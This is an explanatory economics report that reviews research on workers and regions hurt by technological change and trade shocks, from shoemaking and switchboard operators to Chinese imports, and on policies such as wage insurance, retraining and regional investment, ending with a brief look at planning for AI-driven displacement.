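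The shoemakers' sons suffered lasting losses, unlike the young women who came after the telephone operators. Before the stitcher, 29 percent of shoemakers' sons followed their fathers into the trade, and that share roughly halved within a decade. In 1880 and 1900, sons from the most exposed counties worked in occupations that paid up to 7.6 percent less, and Cockriel estimates their total loss at up to 2.5 years of wages. They were also less likely to be in school in 1880, probably partly because their fathers had less money.

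The children of other families gained, because the stitcher turned a skilled trade into factory work that was open to poorer and less literate people. Before the stitcher, the fathers of young people entering the shoe industry owned about 40 percent more property than the fathers of other young workers. By 1880, the fathers of new entrants owned about 50 percent less.

In England, the mechanization of the same trade mainly harmed young men who might otherwise have entered it. *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (Vipond, 2024) used census records to follow English bootmakers over the second half of the nineteenth century. About 152,000 artisan jobs disappeared and 144,000 new jobs appeared, mostly in Leicestershire and Northamptonshire. Existing bootmakers, particularly the men, rarely lost their place in the trade. The artisan trade shrank mainly because fewer young men entered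 it.

Vipond argues that the speed of adoption determines which workers are harmed. When machines spread slowly, some customers still want handmade boots, and older workers can supply them until they retire, while young people have to find other work. But the older men's incomes may have fallen even if they stayed in the trade. Cockriel's property data show how a craftsman could become poorer as his trade declined.

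### Declining occupations in Sweden

Gradual decline also seems to explain why Swedish workers lost so little. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) uses Swedish records to add up the earnings until 2013 of people who were 25 to 36 years old and employed in 1985. It counts an occupation as declining if its employment in the United States fell by more than 25 percent between the mid-1980s and 2016. About 13 percent of Swedish employees worked in such occupations in 1985, including typists, switchboard operators and machine fitters.

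People in declining occupations earned about 5 percent less over the whole period than similar people in other occupations. When Edin and colleagues compared them with people doing similar work in similar industries, the loss was about 2 percent. The results were broadly similar for occupations that particular technologies had replaced.

These losses are smaller than those usually found after mass layoffs, partly because an occupation can shrink through retirement and reduced hiring, and workers can look for another job while they still have one. But the average includes everyone who worked in the occupation in 1985, whether or not they were ever laid off. If one typist in ten lost 30 percent of her earnings and the other nine lost nothing, the average loss would be 3 percent. The Swedish figures therefore measure the expected loss from working in a declining occupation, which may be smaller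 than the loss from being laid off.

The lowest-paid third of workers in each occupation lost 8 to 11 percent. A simple economic model in which people can change occupations freely predicts the reverse. In that model, the best typists lose the most, because they are unlikely to be equally outstanding as cashiers, and the worst typists lose little. Edin and colleagues suggest that low earners have more trouble moving to another occupation, so they stay in the declining one or spend longer out of work. Unemployment accounted for about a third of the employment that workers in declining occupations lost.

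Sweden's retraining programs may have limited the losses, although the researchers found similarly modest losses in the United States, where their estimates were less precise. The estimates also assume that technology did not, on average, harm workers in the other occupations. That seems reasonable for Sweden in this period, when median real wages grew by about 1.8 percent a year.

The study does not measure how the decline affected younger people who would otherwise have entered these occupations. If employers shrank an occupation by hiring less, those younger people may have borne part of the harm.

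### Robots and the way up

Technology can also reduce the lifetime earnings of people who never lose a job, by removing the better jobs they would have moved into. *Robotization and occupational mobility* (Petrova, Schubert and colleagues, 2026) studies this using "career value", the present value of the lifetime earnings a worker can expect, given her occupation and local labor market. Suppose two jobs both pay $45,000, but people in one often become managers and people in the other rarely do. The first has a higher career value, although a comparison of wages would show no difference.

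The researchers used more than 18 million American resumes to estimate how often people moved from each occupation to every other, and combined these estimates with local wage data. They estimated each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries. A struggling local economy might affect both robot use and careers, so they relied on the part of American robot adoption predicted by adoption in Europe.

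One additional robot per 1,000 workers lowered career values by about 1.5 percent, or $3,360. Two thirds of this loss came from lower wages and the rest from fewer moves into better-paid occupations, which would not show up in a study of wages alone. Workers with 6 to 20 years of experience lost the most, and a college degree gave little protection.

These estimates are less direct than the telephone study's, because Petrova and colleagues used local industries to infer where the robots were. If the estimates are right, studies that compare displaced workers with neighbors who kept their jobs will understate the total harm, because some of those neighbors have lost a chance of promotion.

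### How far the cases agree

Most of these studies find that technology does the most harm to people who have to leave an occupation after years in it. Their estimates of the losses differ, partly because some measure people who lost a job and others measure everyone in an occupation. A Swedish typist in 1985 could expect a modest loss on average, while an American laid off from a declining occupation could expect to do worse than other displaced workers.

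The studies' findings also differ for the next cohort. Young women in the telephone cities found other work, but the American shoemakers' sons were still in worse-paid occupations forty years later, possibly because they had expected to inherit a skilled trade. For most young women, operating a switchboard was a short-lived job that did not depend on inheriting a trade.

In all these cases, employers still wanted people for other work. Offices needed typists, American farms and factories took on former shoemakers, and Swedish workers could change occupations in a growing economy. People did worse where there was less demand for other work. Feigenbaum and Gross found that in the cities where the Great Depression was most severe, young women's employment did fall after the telephone company replaced its operators.

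Workers displaced by the mechanization of spinning in Britain came closer to having no other work to turn to. *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution*, a working paper by the historian Benjamin Schneider, estimates that hand spinning employed up to 20 percent of women and children by about 1770, before machines took over the work. Schneider's *A historical episode of job destroying technology* reports how 1,563 parishes answered a later survey about local employment. Women had little or only irregular work in 34 percent of these parishes and none in 14 percent. Some parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked. Other causes may have contributed to the shortage, but it suggests that when a technology removes a very common kind of work, many places may have nothing to replace it for decades.

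## Did the American regions hit by Chinese imports recover?

On average, the regions hit hardest by Chinese imports regained as many jobs as they had lost, but their employment rates probably stayed lower than they would have been without the imports. Most of the job growth came from people new to the local labor market, and most of the new jobs paid badly. People who had worked in local factories in 2000 were still earning less in 2019 than similar workers elsewhere.

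Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2025), in *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*, estimate that Chinese competition eliminated 1.5 to 2 million US manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007, about a quarter of the manufacturing jobs lost in those years. The losses fell heavily on towns that made things like textiles, furniture and home electronics, though they were small relative to a national workforce of well over 100 million.

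### Measuring a place's exposure

Before these studies, most economists expected such losses to spread thinly across the country. If a furniture factory in North Carolina closed, its workers could move to another industry or city, and the extra competition for jobs would lower pay slightly for similar workers everywhere. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), Autor, Dorn and Hanson tested this by comparing 722 commuting zones that faced different amounts of Chinese competition.

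They calculated each zone's exposure from the industries its people worked in:

ΔIPᵢ = Σⱼ sᵢⱼ ΔIPⱼ

Here sᵢⱼ is the share of zone i's workers in industry j in 2000. ΔIPⱼ is the growth in American imports from China in that industry, as a percentage of everything Americans bought from the industry at the start. Suppose 20 percent of a zone's workers make furniture and nobody else there competes with China. If furniture imports from China grow by an amount equal to 10 percent of the American furniture market, the zone's exposure is 0.2 × 10, or 2 percentage points.

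Imports can also rise for reasons inside the United States. If American sofa makers fell behind through their own mistakes, stores would buy more Chinese sofas and American factories would cut jobs. In a simple comparison, those job losses would wrongly be attributed to China. To isolate the part of the import growth that came from China, the researchers used Chinese exports to eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, as an instrument, which is a variable that predicts the supposed cause (here, American imports from China) but should have no other connection with the outcome (jobs in American towns). If China starts selling far more sofas in all eight countries, the reason is probably in China. The estimates use only the part of each zone's exposure that these foreign sales predict.

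The regressions also hold constant manufacturing's share of each zone's employment. In effect, they compare factory towns that made goods China exported heavily, such as sofas, with factory towns that made goods it exported little of.

The instrument would fail if something other than China, such as a new labor-saving machine, hurt the same industries across the rich world. Autor and colleagues think automation is an unlikely explanation. The zones most exposed to automation were mostly different from those most exposed to China, and technological progress did not suddenly speed up after 2001.

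Like most displacement studies, these comparisons also cannot detect an effect that was the same everywhere, such as jobs that cheap Chinese parts created evenly across the country. If they show a job gain in an exposed place, that gain is relative to less exposed places.

### Employment rates up to 2019

China supplied 23 percent of America's manufactured imports in 2010 and about the same share in 2018. If exposed places were going to adjust once the competition stopped growing, the adjustment should have been visible in the 2010s. Autor and colleagues therefore estimated the effect separately for every end year up to 2019.

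Estimates show no recovery in employment rates in the regions hit by Chinese imports. By 2019 the imports had reduced the share of working-age adults with a manufacturing job by 1.54 percentage points, or 55 percent of the total fall. Both figures are midpoints between estimates from two sources, a count of jobs and a household survey. About 86 percent of the manufacturing loss became a loss in overall employment, so other work had made up for little of it.

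To get these national figures, the researchers multiplied the effect of one point of exposure by the average zone's exposure. This assumes that Chinese imports had no effect in a zone with no exposure. Comparing zones cannot establish that, so the figure of 55 percent is less certain than the finding that exposed places did worse than others.

By 2019, income per person had also risen 1.8 percentage points less in a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. Government payments offset little of this gap. Most of the extra money came through Social Security and Medicare, which people usually receive after retiring or qualifying as disabled, while spending on programs for poor households hardly changed.

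Recovery depended heavily on how many college graduates a place had. Where graduates were scarce, each point of exposure lowered the share of adults in manufacturing jobs by 1.7 points but the overall employment rate by 2.5 points, so employers outside manufacturing must have cut jobs too. The working-age population there did not shrink. Where graduates were common, the employment rate eventually rose, and the effect on income had almost disappeared by 2016. But the working-age population there fell by about 9 percent for each point of exposure, so the employment rate recovered largely because people left.

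Even the zones most exposed to Chinese imports had very different workforces to begin with. Hickory, a center of furniture making, and Raleigh, both in North Carolina, were among the most exposed 5 percent. In 2000, 43 percent of working-age adults around Hickory worked in manufacturing and 16 percent had a bachelor's degree. Around Raleigh, 17 percent worked in manufacturing and 34 percent had a degree.

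Coal regions had already gone through a similar decline. American coal mining jobs fell from about 264,000 in 1979 to 80,000 in 2000, and in 2006 employment rates were still lower in the zones that had depended most on coal. Their populations did not clearly shrink until about 25 years after the decline began. By contrast, the zones hit hardest by the 2007–2009 recession had regained about half of their lost employment rate by 2019. Places seem to recover faster from a recession than from the loss of a main industry. However, the recession zones had been growing unusually fast beforehand, so they may have had less to regain than the figures suggest.

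### More jobs, but a lower employment rate

In 2025 the three economists returned to the question in *Places versus people*, written with Maggie Jones and Bradley Setzler. Autor and colleagues used payroll records from 43 states to follow individual workers from 2000 to 2019 as they changed employers, industries and towns. They linked the payroll data to census and tax records showing workers' age, sex, education and whether they were born abroad.

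The reported results are for a zone whose exposure was one standard deviation above average. More than a third of manufacturing workers lived in a zone at least this exposed. Compared with what it would have had with average exposure, by 2010 such a zone had lost factory jobs equal to 0.8 percent of its working-age population in 2000 and gained other jobs equal to 0.5 percent. By 2019 the factory losses had reached 1.4 percent, or about one manufacturing job in seven, but the gains in other jobs had reached 3.5 percent, for a net gain of 2.1 percent.

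In 2010, the same zone's employment rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been, and in 2019 it was still about 1 point lower.

Both results can be true because the population also grew. Suppose a place has 1,000 adults and 700 jobs. It loses 100 factory jobs, then gains 100 adults and 120 jobs in clinics, schools and shops. It now has 720 jobs, but its employment rate has fallen from 70 percent to about 65 percent.

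The people who lived there before may have done worse than either number suggests. If 80 of the 100 newcomers have jobs, the original 1,000 residents hold the other 640 jobs, so their employment rate has fallen from 70 to 64 percent.

Employment rates in the regions hit by Chinese imports had probably not recovered by 2019. In 2021, Autor and colleagues found a statistically clear shortfall at the end of the decade in both of their data sources. The 2025 estimate for 2019, however, is too imprecise to rule out a full recovery.

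The population growth is also open to doubt. According to the 2025 study, the working-age population of a heavily exposed zone grew by 3 to 5 percent more than it would have with average exposure. The 2021 study found no such growth, and found that the foreign-born population had shrunk in exposed places. One possible reason is that the 2021 regressions adjusted for each zone's education level, age structure and share of immigrants, while the main 2025 regressions adjusted only for region and the share of manufacturing. Some of the later growth might therefore have happened without Chinese imports. When Autor and colleagues adjusted for earlier age structure or earlier population growth, the estimate fell from about 5 percent to 3 percent.

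If the population grew less than the 2025 study suggests, the number of jobs probably recovered less too. This uncertainty about population does not affect the estimated losses of the original factory workers, because the researchers followed those people directly.

### Who took the new jobs, and what they paid

Because the payroll records follow individuals, Autor and colleagues could work out which movements of people produced the net gain of 2.1 percent.

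| Source of the change in a heavily exposed zone | Effect on jobs by 2019, as a percentage of the working-age population in 2000 |
|---|---|
| People who were under 18 in 2000 | +1.68 |
| Adults who had no recorded job in 2000 | +1.04 |
| Fewer workers leaving for jobs in other zones | +0.29 |
| Fewer workers arriving from jobs in other zones | −0.58 |
| More workers leaving employment | −0.42 |

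Workers who turned 65 account for the small remainder.

Many of the young people who started work in exposed zones were US-born Hispanics, and about a quarter were immigrants. The adults with no recorded job in 2000 were largely immigrants who found their first American job there. Women accounted for nearly three quarters of the net gain in jobs, and college graduates for more than nine tenths. Employment among people without a degree did not catch up with less exposed places until 2019, and even then fewer Black and white Americans without a degree had jobs there.

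More than half of the gross job gains were in health care and education, followed by retail, then restaurants and other hospitality businesses. These jobs generally paid less than the lost factory jobs, more than 80 percent of which had paid wages in the middle or top third of American earnings in 2000. Of the net growth in jobs across all industries, 62 percent was in the bottom third and only 6 percent in the top third. College graduates gained jobs at every pay level, so the decline in pay mainly affected people without a degree.

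Manufacturing had paid workers without a degree particularly well. In 2000, 83 percent of those in manufacturing were in industries that paid more than average for the same kind of worker, compared with 37 percent of those in the rest of the economy. All of the net job growth in exposed zones was in industries that paid less than average. Lost pay premiums may therefore explain more of the damage in these zones than they did among displaced workers in Washington State.

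Autor and colleagues offer a possible explanation for how a place could gain jobs after losing the industry that brought in its money. As former factory workers grew old, their Social Security and Medicare benefits paid for local health care and other services. Immigrants and recent graduates moved in to do this work, and their children needed schools. Services like these also employ more people per dollar of sales than a factory does, so the number of jobs could grow even while income per person fell. In their 2025 essay, Autor, Dorn and Hanson add that low rents and empty commercial buildings may have made it cheap to start a business.

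The researchers have not tested this explanation, but it fits the growth in health care jobs and in the number of elderly residents. If it is right, the recovery depended partly on money from outside the region, including payroll taxes on workers in other regions. If AI reduced the demand for labor everywhere, payroll tax revenue would shrink, and governments would have to find the money somewhere else.

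### What happened to the original factory workers

Most people who worked in manufacturing in an exposed zone in 2000 stayed in manufacturing until they retired. Fewer young people entered the sector, which accounts for 56 percent of its decline. Similarly, in Victorian bootmaking, older men usually kept their trade and fewer young men joined it.

In 2010, former factory workers from a heavily exposed zone were about one percentage point less likely to have a job than similar workers elsewhere. By 2019 most of that gap had closed, but they were 2.5 points more likely to have a non-manufacturing job in their original zone, 1.2 points less likely to still have a manufacturing job there, and 1.6 points less likely to have a job in another zone.

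Autor, Dorn and Hanson report that in 2019 manufacturing workers from places exposed to Chinese imports still earned less than comparable workers from less exposed places, though the best-paid third had largely caught up. The lowest-paid third lost the most employment, and fewer of them climbed into the top third of earnings. Workers in the middle third became more likely to fall into the bottom third, and even those who stayed in local manufacturing were less likely to reach the top third.

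These averages include people whose factories never closed, so they probably understate the losses of those who were laid off. The pattern resembles that in Washington State, where displaced workers eventually worked almost as many hours as before, but for lower hourly pay.

Some employers adapted much better than their workers. According to Autor and colleagues, Bloom, Handley, Kurmann and Luck found that about 40 percent of the trade-induced shift from manufacturing to other jobs between 1997 and 2007 took place within existing firms. For example, a company might close a plant in the South and hire designers and marketing staff in a richer city, where few of the plant's workers will get the new jobs. In heavily exposed zones, factory workers moving into other local industries account for only about 14 percent of the decline in manufacturing jobs, and even less of the growth in other jobs.

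The two research groups have also disagreed about whether exposed places gained other jobs at all. In an earlier version of their work, Bloom and his coauthors found that these places did. In 2021 Autor and colleagues found no such gain, although they agreed that employment recovered in well-educated places and stayed low in less educated ones. In 2025 Autor's group got results closer to those of Bloom's group, partly because they now compared the number of jobs with each place's original population instead of its current one. They also mention related results by Pierce, Schott and Tello-Trillo, who used census records on individual workers.

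### Why so few people left

Economists had good reason to expect people to leave places that lost their factories. Edward Glaeser, who commented on the 2021 study, notes that more than 6 percent of Americans moved to another county every year from 1950 to 1992. In theory, people keep moving out of a depressed area until those who stay are about as well off as similar people elsewhere.

Workers in the exposed zones became less likely to take a job elsewhere. Autor and colleagues found that this was due to white workers, while Black and Hispanic workers became more likely to leave. Workers from other zones also became less likely to move in. The drop in arrivals outweighed the drop in departures, so migration between zones reduced employment in the exposed zones.

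People may have stayed for several reasons. A family may not have the money to move after a layoff, or may rely on relatives nearby for childcare. When a town declines, rents and house prices fall, which gives tenants a reason to stay and makes it harder for owners to sell and buy elsewhere. The other places where a furniture worker knows people may have been losing factories at the same time. Autor and colleagues could not tell from their data which of these reasons mattered most.

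Glaeser suggests that housing in the destination cities may be part of the problem. He notes that since about 1980, poor Americans have largely stopped moving from low-wage states to high-wage ones. One likely reason is that high-wage areas restrict building, which raises rents enough to cancel out what a low-paid worker would gain by moving. Glaeser thinks occupational licenses could also hold people back, since a worker may need a new one to change occupation or to do the same job in another state. But he suspects that a simple test would find no effect.

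He also questions whether the competition stopped growing in 2010, and suggests that the shock may have come repeatedly rather than all at once. China's share of world manufacturing exports kept rising until 2015, and a company that switched products to escape Chinese competition might have faced it again a few years later.

If the shock lasted until 2015, exposed places had only about four years to adjust before the data end in 2019, so it is less surprising that their employment rates had not recovered. The later finding that job growth sped up after 2014 fits this view, although the strong national economy of those years could also explain it.

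### How large was the harm, and who gained?

*You Autor Know*, a critique from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, argues that the estimated effect of Chinese imports tends to shrink by more than half when researchers correct problems in the original studies. It objects, for example, that an early paper combined data from the 1990s with data from after 2000, when imports grew much faster. That objection does not apply to the 2021 and 2025 studies, whose main estimates start in 2000 or 2001. Other corrections might still reduce their estimates. Smaller estimates would mean that imports destroyed fewer jobs, but would not show that the people who lost them recovered.

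The regional comparisons also leave out the lower prices that Chinese imports brought to almost everyone. Prices seem to have fallen by similar amounts for rich and poor households and in different parts of the country. Autor and colleagues cite an estimate by Jaravel and Sager which implies that Chinese competition lowered American consumer prices by about 1.25 percent. In a place where that competition lowered income per person by 1 percent, the average resident would have been slightly better off, though a laid-off factory worker would not.

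Autor and colleagues weighed this gain against each commuting zone's loss of income relative to the national average to count the zones that lost overall. Using Jaravel and Sager's estimate of the gain, 82 zones with 6.3 percent of the population were still worse off. Economic models of trade imply a much smaller average gain of about 0.2 percent, and with that figure 223 zones with about a third of the population were worse off. Neither count includes harms that income does not measure, such as the increase in deaths from drugs and alcohol in exposed places.

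## What helps displaced workers and declining regions recover?

Regions that lost their factories recovered most often when many residents had been to college or other industries were growing. Wage subsidies for older people and some kinds of training have raised displaced workers' earnings. But the main American program for these workers reached only a small share of people who lost jobs to imports, and most of these policies work by helping people into jobs that employers already want to fill.

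### Former factory cities in six countries

Gagliardi, Moretti and Serafinelli (2023), in *The World's Rust Belts*, followed 1,993 cities in France, West Germany, Great Britain, Italy, Japan and the United States from the year each country's manufacturing employment peaked until 2010. The peak came in 1970 in Britain and the United States, 1980 in France and Italy, and 1990 in Germany and Japan. The researchers call a city a former manufacturing hub if its share of workers in manufacturing was in the top third for its country in the peak year. They count a hub as recovered if its total employment then grew at least as fast as the national average.

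About 34 percent of the hubs recovered. The share was highest in Germany, at 47 percent, and lowest in the United States, at 17 percent. The other four countries were close to the average. Among the fifth of American cities that had depended most on manufacturing, only 6 percent recovered.

These figures should be compared with roughly 50 percent, because about half of the hubs would have grown faster than average if losing manufacturing had done them no lasting harm. German hubs therefore did almost as well as other German cities, while American hubs did far worse than other American cities.

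Germany's higher recovery rate may partly reflect the shorter period studied. The German data cover only two decades after the peak, compared with four in the United States, and the gap between hubs and other cities widened with each decade. But the Japanese data also cover two decades, and a smaller share of hubs recovered there. The study also counts jobs rather than tracking the people who lost them, and new jobs may go mostly to newcomers, as they did in the places hit by Chinese imports.

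Cities with similar shares of manufacturing jobs often had very different employment growth afterward. In Ohio, manufacturing employed 35 percent of workers in Columbus and 39 percent in Toledo in 1970. Over the next forty years, employment grew about 1 percent a decade faster than the national average in Columbus and 13 percent a decade slower in Toledo. In northeastern Italy, Padua and Udine had nearly equal shares of factory workers in 1980. Employment then grew 7 percent a decade faster than the national average in Padua and 3 percent a decade slower in Udine.

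Columbus and Padua both have large universities, and Gagliardi and colleagues found that education predicted recovery more generally. Cities with many graduates grew no faster than cities with few before the manufacturing peak, but they grew faster afterwards, and the gap widened every decade. They lost factory jobs about as quickly as other cities, but seem to have gained more jobs in fields such as research, finance and education. American hubs had especially few graduates compared with the rest of the country, which explains part of their poor record.

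Education could be a result of growth rather than its cause, because graduates may move to cities with good prospects. To deal with this, Gagliardi and colleagues used driving distance to the nearest long-established college as an instrument for the share of graduates. They estimate that one additional percentage point of graduates raised employment growth by about 3 percentage points per decade, which is a very large effect given that the average city grew by 7.5 percent a decade. Some of it may come from other advantages of being near an old university, such as a big hospital, although cities close to old colleges had not been growing faster before the peak.

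Work by Howard, Weinstein and Yang, which Gagliardi and colleagues cite, points the same way. It compares American counties that received a teacher-training college with those that received an insane asylum. A county had reason to welcome either one, but only the colleges could grow into regional universities. The counties with a university coped better when manufacturing declined.

Pittsburgh lost a third of its population after its steel, railroad and mining industries collapsed in the 1970s and 1980s. Its universities helped attract employers in medicine, robotics and software, and the region now spends two and a half times the national average per person on research and development. Pittsburgh recovered largely by adding jobs for graduates, so a city that loses office work to AI could not count on recovering the same way.

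### How a region's decline can feed itself

In Brazil, the regions that lost the most trade protection kept falling further behind for well over a decade. Between 1990 and 1995, the government cut the average import tariff from 30.5 percent to 12.8 percent. Clothing and rubber makers lost more than 30 percentage points of protection, while farming and mining lost little. *Trade Reform and Regional Dynamics* (Dix-Carneiro and Kovak, 2014) measured each region's exposure from these cuts and the region's mix of industries, then used 25 years of employment records to follow formal jobs (registered jobs with legal protections).

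The harm grew over time, contrary to standard theory. The effect on regional earnings was three times as large after twenty years as after ten, according to *Trade Liberalization and Regional Dynamics* (Dix-Carneiro and Kovak, 2017). The working-age population of the hard-hit regions did not shrink relative to other regions. At first more people there were out of work, and many of them eventually found informal jobs, which tend to pay less and offer no legal protection.

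The American studies leave open whether factory towns struggled for so long because Chinese competition kept growing, as Glaeser suggested. In Brazil, tariffs stayed fairly stable after 1995, so repeated tariff cuts cannot explain why losses there kept growing.

Dix-Carneiro and Kovak think the reason is that factories and machines are slow to move to other regions after a tariff cut. The owner of a shirt factory may keep it running because she has already paid for the sewing machines. When they wear out, she buys new ones for a factory in another region, so some of the jobs disappear years after the tariff cut. The workers who stay have fewer machines and produce less, so other employers will pay them less.

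Firms also benefit from having suppliers, customers and experienced workers nearby, an advantage economists call agglomeration. When a factory closes, the remaining firms lose a little of this advantage, and some may then close or leave too.

Lost wages hurt local businesses too. Gagliardi and colleagues cite Moretti's estimate that for every manufacturing job an American city loses, it eventually loses another 1.6 jobs in local services such as shops, restaurants and construction. Estimates for European countries are smaller.

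Falling rents and wages can counteract a region's decline by attracting new employers. In Brazil the losses began to level off in the late 2000s. Pittsburgh declined for many years before it recovered, so even a long, self-reinforcing decline can be reversible.

New demand can also make up for the jobs that trade destroys. Dauth, Findeisen and Suedekum (2014), in *The Rise of the East and the Far East*, studied German regions between 1988 and 2008, when trade with China and Eastern Europe grew enormously. Regions whose industries competed with the imports lost many jobs, but regions that specialized in exports gained more. They estimate that this trade added about 442,000 jobs in Germany overall, almost all of them from trade with Eastern Europe.

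*The effect of an increase in imports from China on local labor markets in Japan* (Taniguchi, 2019) found that Chinese imports raised manufacturing employment in the Japanese regions exposed to them. Japanese factories used many of the imports as cheap parts for their own products. In Germany, however, the gains and losses largely fell in different regions, so a textile worker whose mill closed did not necessarily benefit when a machine maker elsewhere hired more people.

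### Wage insurance

Many displaced workers can find a job only if they accept much lower pay, and the longer they wait for a better one, the worse their offers may become. Wage insurance temporarily covers part of the difference between their old and new pay, which gives them a reason to return to work sooner.

The United States offered wage insurance to workers aged 50 and over through Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program for people who lost jobs because of foreign competition. The insurance paid half the difference between the old and new wage for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000 in total. A worker whose pay fell from $50,000 a year to $42,000 would have received $4,000 a year.

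*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared people who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50, using records of 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms. Both groups could get training and extended unemployment benefits, but only the older group could get wage insurance.

Disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, which may lead some people to stop working. Hyman and colleagues corrected for this by comparing approved workers with those whose petitions for Trade Adjustment Assistance the government had rejected. For example, if employment at age 50 rose by 6 percentage points among the approved workers but fell by 3 points among the rejected ones, they would estimate the effect of wage insurance at 9 points.

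In the first two years after the layoff, people eligible for wage insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job, but the difference disappeared after four years. Over those four years, eligible workers earned about $18,000 more in wages, not counting the insurance payments, than workers just too young to qualify, who earned $68,630 on average. Most of the gain came from going back to work about three months earlier.

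Hyman and colleagues found no sign that wage insurance pushed people into bad jobs, as critics had feared, or helped them move into growing industries, as supporters had hoped. They estimate that the program more than paid for itself, because the government collected more tax and paid less in unemployment benefits.

Similar schemes elsewhere have had weaker results, possibly because of their rules. A Canadian trial required people to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and a German program required them to apply before they started the new job. Few people used either. The American results also come from a small program. *Wage Insurance* (2024), a summary by the same three economists on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, warns that employers might offer lower wages if they knew many applicants would receive a subsidy.

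### Retraining

Younger workers in Trade Adjustment Assistance generally had to enroll in training to receive the extended benefits. For decades, most evaluations found that this did little to raise their earnings. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) reviews this research for Equitable Growth. In the best-known evaluation, from 2012, the research firm Mathematica estimated that the program left society about $53,800 worse off per participant.

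That figure may be too pessimistic, because Mathematica followed people for only four years. Trainees give up wages at the start and can benefit only later, and many in this study finished their courses during the Great Recession. By the fourth year, they had nearly caught up with the comparison group. The two groups may also have differed in ways the data did not capture.

Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, made a fairer comparison by using how the Department of Labor handled applications. An investigator decided whether imports or offshoring had caused a layoff, and some investigators approved far more cases from the same industry than others did. Groups of workers were assigned to investigators almost at random, so Hyman could compare similar workers, some of whom got into the program only because their investigator was lenient.

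In data on 300,000 displaced workers, those who retrained gave up about $10,000 in wages during their courses, but ten years after the layoff they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who had not retrained. About a third of the gain came from higher pay and the rest from working more.

By the tenth year, however, the trainees were earning no more per year than the others. Hyman suspects that the skills they learned were in demand only briefly, since the gains faded only in states where courses were short. The program cost about $25,000 a year for each trainee, and training usually lasted two years. Hyman estimates that the money earned a return of between 0 and 9 percent a year, which he considers a lower bound because not everyone who qualified took part.

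Retraining also made workers from counties with above-average unemployment about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another commuting zone and about 28 points more likely to change industry. By contrast, few factory workers left the American towns that Chinese imports hit hardest.

But most of those workers never entered the program. According to Leibenluft, it covered about 130,000 people a year between 2004 and 2006, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training, at a time when Chinese competition was eliminating up to 2 million jobs. Congress let the program lapse in 2022.

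Training for a particular industry seems to have more lasting effects. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) examines randomized trials of programs that screen applicants, teach them skills for a specific line of work, and provide other support during training. Participants' earnings rose by 12 to 34 percent, mainly because they moved into better-paying industries and occupations, and the gains persisted.

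Gains of that size would make up for much of what a typical displaced worker loses, but the people in these trials were low-wage workers who had passed a screening. A 20 percent raise is $5,000 for someone who earns $25,000. It would not bring a steelworker whose new job pays $40,000 back to the $60,000 he used to earn, and the trials do not show whether a 55-year-old man who has worked in only one trade would gain as much as the participants did.

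### Investing in a place or protecting its industries

A large investment can set off the same process that drives regional decline, but in reverse. In 1933 the US government set up the Tennessee Valley Authority, which built dams, power lines and roads in one of the poorest parts of the country. *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push* (Kline and Moretti, 2014) compared the region with others where politicians had proposed similar authorities but Congress never approved them.

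Farm employment in the Tennessee Valley grew while the region received federal money, but the gains disappeared after the money stopped. Manufacturing employment continued to grow faster than elsewhere for decades afterwards. Kline and Moretti attribute this to agglomeration, since the first factories made the region more attractive to later ones. Because factories paid better than farms, incomes in the region rose too.

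The rest of the country gained much less. Kline and Moretti estimate that the dams and roads themselves raised the productivity of American manufacturing enough to cover the program's cost. But equal losses in other regions offset the additional growth that came from factories clustering in Tennessee. This kind of investment can therefore help a declining region catch up, but much of the resulting growth may come at the expense of other places.

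The United States has spent very little by comparison on places that lost jobs to trade. After the 1993 trade agreement with Mexico and Canada, Congress created a fund for communities that lost jobs because of it, but Leibenluft reports that the fund received less than $45 million in total. Programs for former factory cities usually subsidize buildings and equipment, and Gagliardi and colleagues suggest that investing in local colleges could also help.

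Governments also try to help such places with tariffs that protect the industries they still have. In 2018 and 2019 the United States raised tariffs on many goods from China and other countries, and some of those countries retaliated with their own. *Help for the Heartland?* (Autor, Beck, Dorn and Hanson, 2024) compared places whose industries gained more protection with places whose industries gained less. The American tariffs had no detectable effect on employment in the protected industries. The foreign tariffs reduced employment, mainly in farming, and federal payments to farmers made up for only part of the damage.

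One likely reason is that tariffs on steel and parts also raised costs for American manufacturers. The study covers only a few years, so it cannot rule out that factories would have returned if companies had expected the tariffs to last for decades. But even long-lasting tariffs would do little for workers whose employers replaced them with software, because tariffs only protect workers from foreign competition.

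### Which policies depend on demand for other work?

Unemployment benefits, disability insurance and pensions replace lost income but do not restore a person's earnings. They work even when no employer is hiring, as long as the government can pay for them. Wage insurance replaces some income for two years and also raises earnings by getting people back to work sooner. But it does not lead to better-paid jobs, and lower hourly pay was the main long-run loss for long-serving workers in Washington State. Among the policies for individual workers, only training raised pay itself, and under Trade Adjustment Assistance that effect faded.

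Wage insurance and training both depend on employers wanting to hire more people. Hyman and colleagues found that wage insurance worked about as well in areas with high unemployment as elsewhere. That is encouraging, but even in those areas most people who wanted work had it, and the program was too small to change how many people competed for each job.

In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly varied the share of unemployed young graduates who received job-placement assistance in 235 local labor markets in France. Those who got help found stable jobs sooner, but partly at the expense of job seekers who did not, especially where the labor market was weak. If ten people apply for one vacancy, for example, coaching one of them can change who gets the job, but nine will still be without it. The benefits to those who got help were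 also temporary.

Retraining also depends on demand for workers. The workers in Hyman's study who moved away from depressed counties did well because other counties had jobs for them. Programs for a single industry work best when that industry is hiring, and an industry that AI is about to change may not be hiring for long. If AI reduced demand in most occupations at once, governments could still replace people's income, but restoring their earnings from work would be much harder.

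A benefit also gives a person less economic leverage than a job that pays the same, because she depends on the government's willingness to keep paying it.

### Proposals for AI displacement in 2026

American think tanks published many plans in 2026 for workers who might lose their jobs to AI. They disagree about whether these workers should get help that other unemployed people do not.

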